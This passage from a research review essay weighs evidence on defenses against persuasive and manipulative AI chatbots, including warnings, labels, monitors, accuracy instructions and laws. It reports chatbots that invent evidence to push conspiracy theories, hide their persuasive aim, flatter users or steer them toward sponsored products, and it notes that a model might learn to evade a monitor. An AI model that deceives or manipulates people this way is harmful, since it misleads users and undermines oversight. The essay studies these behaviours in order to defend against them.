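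The predictor in those experiments made the open-source models use more claims, so what it learned from 56,000 conversations looks more like a familiar strategy than a new one. But it could choose only among replies the models would have written anyway, so it had little chance of finding the equivalent of AlphaGo's surprising move. A system trained directly on the predictor's scores could go further.

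Practicing persuasion on simulated users would take almost no resources. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned this way, and its tricks worked on real people. But their simulated user only had to predict which of a few buttons someone would press. A simulated voter has to change its mind for the same reasons as a real one, or the system will learn arguments that work only on simulations. Language models are the obvious choice for simulating voters, but dark patterns fool them in ways that may differ from how they fool people.

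### Vigilance and settled views

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than we tend to think. Like Krebs and Dawkins's receivers, people would have stopped listening to each other if doing so usually harmed them, so they must have ways to check what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider who is making it and look at the reasons given for it. Mercier thinks this explains why so much propaganda and advertising achieves little. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

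Simon makes the related point that a view is harder to shift once someone holds it. The election trials give this some support. By 2024 most Americans had held opinions about Donald Trump for years, and chatbots moved them much less than they moved Canadians and Poles.

The evidence on policy issues points the other way. In the contest with the debaters, 48% of people who had initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Opponents have more room to move, but a firm view should have kept most of them from crossing the middle of the scale. Perhaps they never had one, since people can oppose a policy in a survey after thinking about it for a few seconds.

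That would also explain why people in the trials failed to notice false claims. People can check a claim against what they know only if they know something relevant. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). Vigilance may therefore protect people's views of their own jobs, friends and favorite politicians better than their views on subjects they rarely think about.

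People could also become warier of AI in general, much as the hosts in the brood-parasite model reject strong signals once parasites are common. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, labeling messages as AI-generated has not so far been found to make them less persuasive.

### People as the animals

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper notes that some researchers compare building superhuman AI agents before we can control them to creating a new species with a superhuman intellect. Humans already offer some evidence of how a more intelligent species can steer less intelligent ones. To protect an orchard, growers release a synthetic version of the scent that female moths use to attract mates, which makes it hard for males to find real females. The growers need to know only one response that moths share and be able to manufacture the cue for it, without understanding any individual moth.

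Part of this applies to people facing AI. A company can experiment on millions of users, who can't do the same to it. People also can't stop taking advice, just as a moth can't ignore the scent that lures it.

An AI might start with better information about people than Tinbergen had about gulls. He couldn't ask chicks what made them peck, so he tested them with cardboard heads. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people describe what they fear, what they want and what changed their minds.

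Unlike moths, people can follow arguments. This exposes them to a kind of influence that no animal faces, such as being misled by a long list of statistics. It also means that one person who finds an error in those statistics can explain it to everyone else. People can also ask a second AI to check the first. And people build these systems, choose what to train them for and can withdraw them, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o.

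The comparison can also lead us to overestimate what signals alone can do. Most of our power over animals comes from fences, weapons and control of their food and land. A farmer moves a herd mainly by opening one gate and closing another. AI systems might gain comparable power if people let them control money, jobs or infrastructure, but they could then get their way without persuading anyone.

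## Which defenses have evidence behind them?

People can install an app, warn each other, rewrite a chatbot's instructions or sue its maker, whereas a moth can't do anything about the synthetic scent in an orchard. How much these defenses help depends on how large their effects are in experiments, how long those effects last, and whether the defenses still work when an exploiter changes its signals in response. Researchers have rarely tested them against an exploiter that adapts, although cuckoos' hosts face that problem.

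### Friction and self-set limits

One simple defense is to make a product slightly harder to reach. People who want to use social media less can install an app called one sec. When they try to open an app such as Instagram, one sec shows a message, makes them wait briefly and offers the option of turning back. Psychologists at the Max Planck Institute and Heidelberg University followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, people turned back 36% of the time. By the end, they also tried to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. If both figures applied in the last week, people entered the apps about 60% less often than they first tried to (1 − 0.64 × 0.63). The researchers' own figure, which TIME reported, was 57%.

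The field study had no control group, and people may install such an app when their use is unusually high and about to fall anyway. A separate online experiment with 500 people tested the three parts of the design. The option to turn back had the strongest effect and the wait also helped, but the message asking people to reflect did not. So the app seems to work more by giving people a way out than by making them think. It reverses obstruction by using the same small effort that a dark pattern puts in front of the cancel button.

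The effect can last for months among people who keep using the tool. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) examined the records of 1,039 users over an average of 13 weeks and found that they tried to open the apps less often over time. But people who didn't like the tool had probably removed it by then.

*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a randomized trial of Wellspent, an app that shows people a full-screen reminder when they reach the time limits they set for their most troublesome apps. They spent less time on those apps than the control group did, but they gained no confidence in their ability to control their use. This fits Allcott and colleagues' finding that people use social media less when they can limit themselves. Gentler measures may wear off sooner. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, which relied on the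 iPhone's built-in features, old habits began to return after a few days.

A platform can't overcome this kind of friction with a more attractive video, because the delay comes before the user sees any video. It could send more notifications or move people to a website the tool doesn't cover, but these studies didn't test either tactic. Friction also doesn't help someone who has to open the app for work.

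### Inoculation

Psychological inoculation warns people that someone may try to manipulate them, then shows them a weak example of a technique and explains how it works, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a harmless form of a virus. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested 90-second videos about five techniques, such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language. People who watched one were better than a control group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The effects on what they said they would share were smaller, at 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations.

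The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube ads. Within a day, some viewers were shown a headline and asked to name the technique in it. Across 22,632 answers from viewers and a control group, the effect was $h = 0.09$, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest meaningful effect. If half of the control group had answered correctly, about 54.5% of the viewers would have done so.

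People also recognize a technique more easily when someone asks them about it than when they have to notice it unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed people the video on emotional language partway through a simulated feed and recorded what they looked at, liked and shared. With real tweets in the feed, the video made essentially no difference. It reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of artificial posts written to test that one technique. Adding artificial posts that used other techniques removed the effect.

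Inoculation could also make people suspicious of everything. Critics reanalyzed experiments on two inoculation games and found that players mostly became more likely to call any news item false. A larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more skeptical overall. But these experiments also asked people to judge the news, so Wang and colleagues' objection still applies.

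The protection also fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change. Its effect fell from 0.74 standard deviations right after reading to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The effect of a game fell from 0.78 to an unreliable 0.24 in nine days. People who remembered more of the lesson tended to stay protected longer. Reminders therefore help, and can extend the effect to three months or more, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association.

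An exploiter could also switch to a technique the lesson didn't cover. Someone who has learned to distrust scapegoating and emotional language has little protection from a chatbot that calmly lists dozens of facts, as the most persuasive chatbots tend to do.

### Labels and warnings

Many lawmakers have tried to protect people by requiring labels on AI-made content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, others were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments increased support by almost 10 points out of 100 on average. The labels made no reliable difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

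A label tells readers that an AI wrote an argument, which may not matter much to them. They want to know whether the argument is good, and an AI can write a good one. People talking to a chatbot also usually know already that it is an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Almost all of them knew it was an AI, even in the group that saw no label.

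| What people saw | Shift toward the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying it was AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The last group saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its aim. This halved the shift and made people less accepting of the campaign behind the chatbot. They wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no label, so the shift didn't shrink because they left sooner. But this form of disclosure relies on the exploiter to reveal its instructions truthfully, so it would need a law and someone to check.

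Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some people before a conversation that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48%. They didn't measurably lower trust in AI in general. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable extra benefit, so a school or a phone maker could give the general warning without knowing anything about a particular chatbot.

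The halving was a small change in absolute terms, less than 2 points out of 100 in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second. People also saw the warning just before a single conversation. If they saw it every day, they might stop paying attention to it, as Tinbergen's chicks did with the red spot.

Warnings seem to help less with shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers each chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

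| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

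The chatbot's persuasion added about 41 percentage points to the 20% expected by chance. The warning and labels reduced this effect by fewer than 6 points, or 14%, and that reduction could be due to chance.

The difference may arise because someone who opposes a policy has a view to defend, whereas someone looking for a novel has asked for a recommendation. A sponsored novel may also be good. When the researchers offered people $1 in place of the book, those whom the chatbot had persuaded gave it up about as often as the others did. After learning which books were sponsored, only about 5 more in every 100 people gave theirs up. But this doesn't explain every case, because warnings also failed to protect people who wrote about social issues with a biased writing assistant.

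The last row of the table suggests that detection could help indirectly. Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion cut the share of people who noticed any bias from 22.3% to 14.6%, but it also reduced the chatbot's influence by 20 points. Labels reduced that influence far less. An exploiter that risks exposure may have to hold back, as a brood parasite does when its hosts reject intense signals. An inspector who could punish obvious steering might protect even people who never notice it, though the subtle chatbot's 40.7% is still twice the rate expected by chance.

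### Warnings during the conversation

Warnings can also appear during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this with 488 people, who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about saving money toward risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, one group saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the manipulative replies, and people could click to see which words were manipulative and what the chatbot might gain. Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without these warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

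This is one of the largest protective effects measured, but it depended on information that users don't normally have. The chatbot had to plan each manipulative tactic before writing its reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan. The researchers tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone and failed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a language model's judgments scored only 0.01 to 0.11 against those of two researchers, who scored only 0.35 to 0.49 against each other. If trained people can't agree on which replies are manipulative, it is hard to train a detector to find them, or to write a law that depends on finding them.

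A monitor that reads only the conversation can still help a little. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested one that appears as an animated dog and warns people about flattery, favored brands and other dark patterns. In a trial with 150 people, warning them as soon as a dark pattern was detected cut how often they followed the chatbot's steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each warning had a reliable effect, but each group had only about 30 people, so the trial could have missed useful effects.

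The people who got the successful warnings were no better at flagging manipulative replies themselves, and 80% of people in the whole trial never flagged one. So a warning can change what people do without teaching them to recognize manipulation, which is encouraging for people who can't look for tricks in every conversation. It also means that testing whether people can spot manipulation is a poor way to find out whether a defense works.

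The chatbots in these trials had no chance to learn how to get past the warnings. If a company trained its chatbot to keep selling while avoiding the monitor, the chatbot would be much harder to defend against. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues used another model to filter out manipulative training examples, the trained model in some cases manipulated more subtly.

### Telling the model to be accurate

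Changing the persuading model's instructions could work better than warning people, and the best test of this comes from four experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

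| Model | Average change when arguing for the theory | Average change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it, so the truth had no consistent advantage. The model's ordinary safeguards made little difference. People rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting a theory. One person who was unsure whether the government was using aircraft trails to control behavior went from a belief rating of 49 to 99 after the model supplied invented evidence.

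Arguing against a theory had some advantages over arguing for one. With the unsafeguarded model, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory they had named, while only 7% moved that far toward one. In the fourth experiment, which tested newer models, people also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After the models argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguing for a theory had much less effect on what people would share. People may be more careful with claims that could embarrass them in public than with what they privately believe.

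In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from about 23% to 6%. The rise in belief shrank by roughly two-thirds, while the model remained about as effective at arguing against the theories.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't do so and often ended up arguing against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. Call the average change in the other 85.2% $x$. For the overall average to be 4.55, we need

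$$0.852\,x - 0.148 \times 14.4 = 4.55,$$

which gives an $x$ of about 7.8. So even when the model did promote the theory, it had about two-thirds of the effect it had without the instruction. Out of the total reduction of about 7.4 points, roughly half came from the conversations where the model didn't argue for the theory and half from weaker persuasion in the rest.

The remaining effect is harder to remove because a model can mislead people with true statements. For example, it can mention that a government once ran a secret experiment without saying that the experiment is unrelated to the theory under discussion. In the most accurate quarter of the third experiment's conversations, belief still rose by about 5 points, though a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to correct.

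One newer model, GPT-5.2, behaved this way without the instruction. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed all four models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in it fell by 14 points. The other three mostly promoted it as instructed. A developer can therefore build in some protection, but a user can't count on it, and an exploiter can choose a different model.

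Correction also worked. After the experiment, people whom the model had misled talked to another copy that explained which claims were false. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. The person who had gone from 49 to 99 ended at 10. But the correction came immediately, from a system that had a record of everything the first model had claimed. The trials don't show how well correction would work on someone who had believed the theory for months and told friends about it, and outside an experiment that person might never hear a correction.

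### What an accuracy rule leaves out

An accuracy rule limits what a model can claim, but many appeals to attachment or the wish for approval aren't factual claims. "You're leaving already?" is a question, and "You had every right to be angry" is a judgment that no fact-checker can mark as false. Even the most effective farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, could be true.

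A model can also flatter someone by choosing which truths to mention. If a user asks about a business plan with one good idea and four fatal problems, an answer that praises only the good idea is accurate but bad advice. The agent in the coin-flip trial had instructions not to lie or hide unfavorable results, and it still determined about 72% of the analysts' decisions. A rule against flattery or one-sidedness would have to cover the whole answer, and a developer would have to test the rule by its effects on people.

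One alternative is to change what the system optimizes. A feed could rank posts by what people say they want to see instead of what they click on. Milli and colleagues simulated this and got a less angry feed, though it contained fewer posts from the other political side. No one actually used this feed, so the simulation can't show whether it would make people better off or whether they would soon switch to a more exciting one.

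An agent could also present the case for each option. This is a natural response to the coin-flip trial, where the agent argued for only one, but Herdagdelen and colleagues didn't test it. Relying on users to ask for the other side probably won't be enough. In the trial of manipulation tags, users asked for it in only 5.5% of their messages, even though the interface displayed warnings that the chatbot was manipulating them.

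The agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on a mistaken AI when they had to commit to an answer first, but also a study of psychiatric risk decisions in which similar measures failed. Most of this evidence comes from single decisions, not long conversations. The coin-flip trial gives another reason for doubt, because 60% of the analysts who had already stated a preference switched when the agent disagreed. This wasn't a test of asking first, though, because the analysts chose whether to state a preference.

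### Laws in force

The European Union has the broadest rules. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

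Many of the effects in the experiments would probably not meet these conditions. Keeping someone in a conversation for another minute and a half is not significant harm, although doing it every night to a lonely person might be. It is also hard to prove that a particular person would have decided differently without the steering. But the ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals, so an authority could use the same random comparisons that an auditor can use to detect steering.

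Article 50 of the same law, which took effect on August 2, 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment the week before it took effect and found that this information made no meaningful difference to persuasion. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model, because those require ads to name their sponsors and explain how they target people. The disclosure rule may still be worth having for other reasons, such as making it harder for a scammer's chatbot to pass as a person. In the United States, two bills from 2023 would have required labels on AI-made content, but neither passed, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

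Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. It has applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024, but it leaves out practices that older consumer and privacy laws cover. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because of its blue checkmark. The checkmark once meant that Twitter had verified who was behind an account, but X began selling it to anyone, so, as in the animal cases, the cue remained without what it used to indicate.

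The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design more directly, and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act doesn't bind companies yet.

The US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of signing people up for Prime subscriptions without their consent and deliberately making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, give customers a clear way to decline Prime, and make canceling easier. It can no longer label the decline button "No, I don't want Free Shipping", wording similar to the shaming Mathur and colleagues found on other shopping sites. The size of the settlement doesn't show how many fewer people now join by accident, though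 Amazon's records could.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was, and must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep coming back, but legislators removed that part.

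The law's remaining requirements mostly don't address what affected adults in the experiments. Kirk and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and still felt sadder when conversations with a warm one ended. The break reminder adds mild friction, but only after three hours. The law may well help in an emergency, which those experiments didn't study.

### Food labels and taxes

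Some food regulations have been in place long enough for researchers to estimate their effects. In 2016, Chile began requiring black warning labels on food high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. It also restricted advertising of these foods to children and banned their sale in schools. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues reported in 2021 that households bought about 24% fewer calories from the labeled products than expected from earlier trends. But people replaced many of those calories with other food, so the total calories they bought were only about 3.5% lower than expected. The rules also took effect together, so the labels may not account for the whole reduction.

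Taxes have clearly affected purchases too. Philadelphia introduced a tax of 1.5 cents an ounce on sweetened drinks in 2017. Christina Roberto and colleagues found that sales at large stores in the city fell by 51% compared with Baltimore, which had no such tax. Some people shopped outside the city, and counting those sales reduced the drop to 38%.

The United Kingdom's tax is the most useful example for designing other rules. It charges manufacturers more for drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters, and the government announced it two years before it began in 2018. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that the share of drinks above that limit fell from 49% in 2015 to 15% in early 2019. Companies had changed their recipes, so people could consume less sugar without noticing the change or resisting temptation. David Pell and colleagues found that a year after the tax began,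 households were getting about 10% less sugar from soft drinks without buying less to drink.

These studies compare outcomes with predictions based on earlier trends or other places, so they are less certain than randomized trials. They also measure purchases, and someone who buys less soda may eat more cake. Still, they provide much stronger evidence than exists for any law on manipulative AI.

British manufacturers are also the closest example in this evidence of an exploiter that adapts. They avoided the tax by using less sugar, which was what the government wanted. A rule for chatbots would need a similar measure, so that companies help users when they try to avoid the penalty. Banning a list of manipulative phrases would encourage companies to find others. Charging companies for the time people spend beyond a limit they set for themselves would be harder to avoid without helping users,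 although companies might then pressure people to set high limits. Manipulation is also harder to measure than the sugar in a drink, since two researchers reading the same conversation could hardly agree on which replies were manipulative.

### The defenses compared

| Defense | Evidence | Measured effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before opening an app | Six-week field study without a control group | 57% fewer openings | Platforms could reach people in other ways |
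| Self-set time limits | Randomized trials | Less time on the chosen apps | Little evidence of wider benefits |
| Inoculation | Many randomized experiments | Better recognition of techniques, lasting weeks | Almost no effect in realistic feeds |
| "Made by AI" label | Randomized experiments | No meaningful effect on persuasion | People already know, or don't mind |
| General warning about persuasion | Two randomized experiments on politics | Attitude change cut by about half | May fade with repetition |
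| Disclosure of a chatbot's aim and instructions | One randomized experiment on politics | Persuasion cut by half | Needs an honest exploiter or an inspector |
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning | One randomized experiment on shopping | 61% to 56% chose sponsored books, possibly chance | People may not mind sponsorship |
| Tags on manipulative replies | One randomized experiment | Belief change cut by 78% | Needs access to the manipulator's plan |
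| Independent monitor | One small randomized experiment | 72% to 54% followed steered advice | Untested against a chatbot trained to evade it |
| Accuracy instruction | Comparison between experiments | Harmful persuasion cut by about two-thirds | Misses flattery, attachment and misleading truths |
| Immediate correction | Before-and-after measurements | Belief fell below its starting point | Untested after a delay |
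| Ranking by stated preference | Simulation | Less anger, fewer opposing views | No test of how users respond |
| Arguing both sides | Not tested in the coin-flip trial | Unknown | Needs a direct test |
| Asking for the user's view first | Experiments on single decisions | Mixed | Little evidence from long conversations |
| Laws on manipulative design and chatbots | Rules and settlements | Effect on users unknown | Hard to define and prove manipulation |
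| Food labels and taxes | Comparisons with earlier trends or other places | Purchases of targeted products down by about a quarter to a half in two cases | No comparable measure for manipulation |
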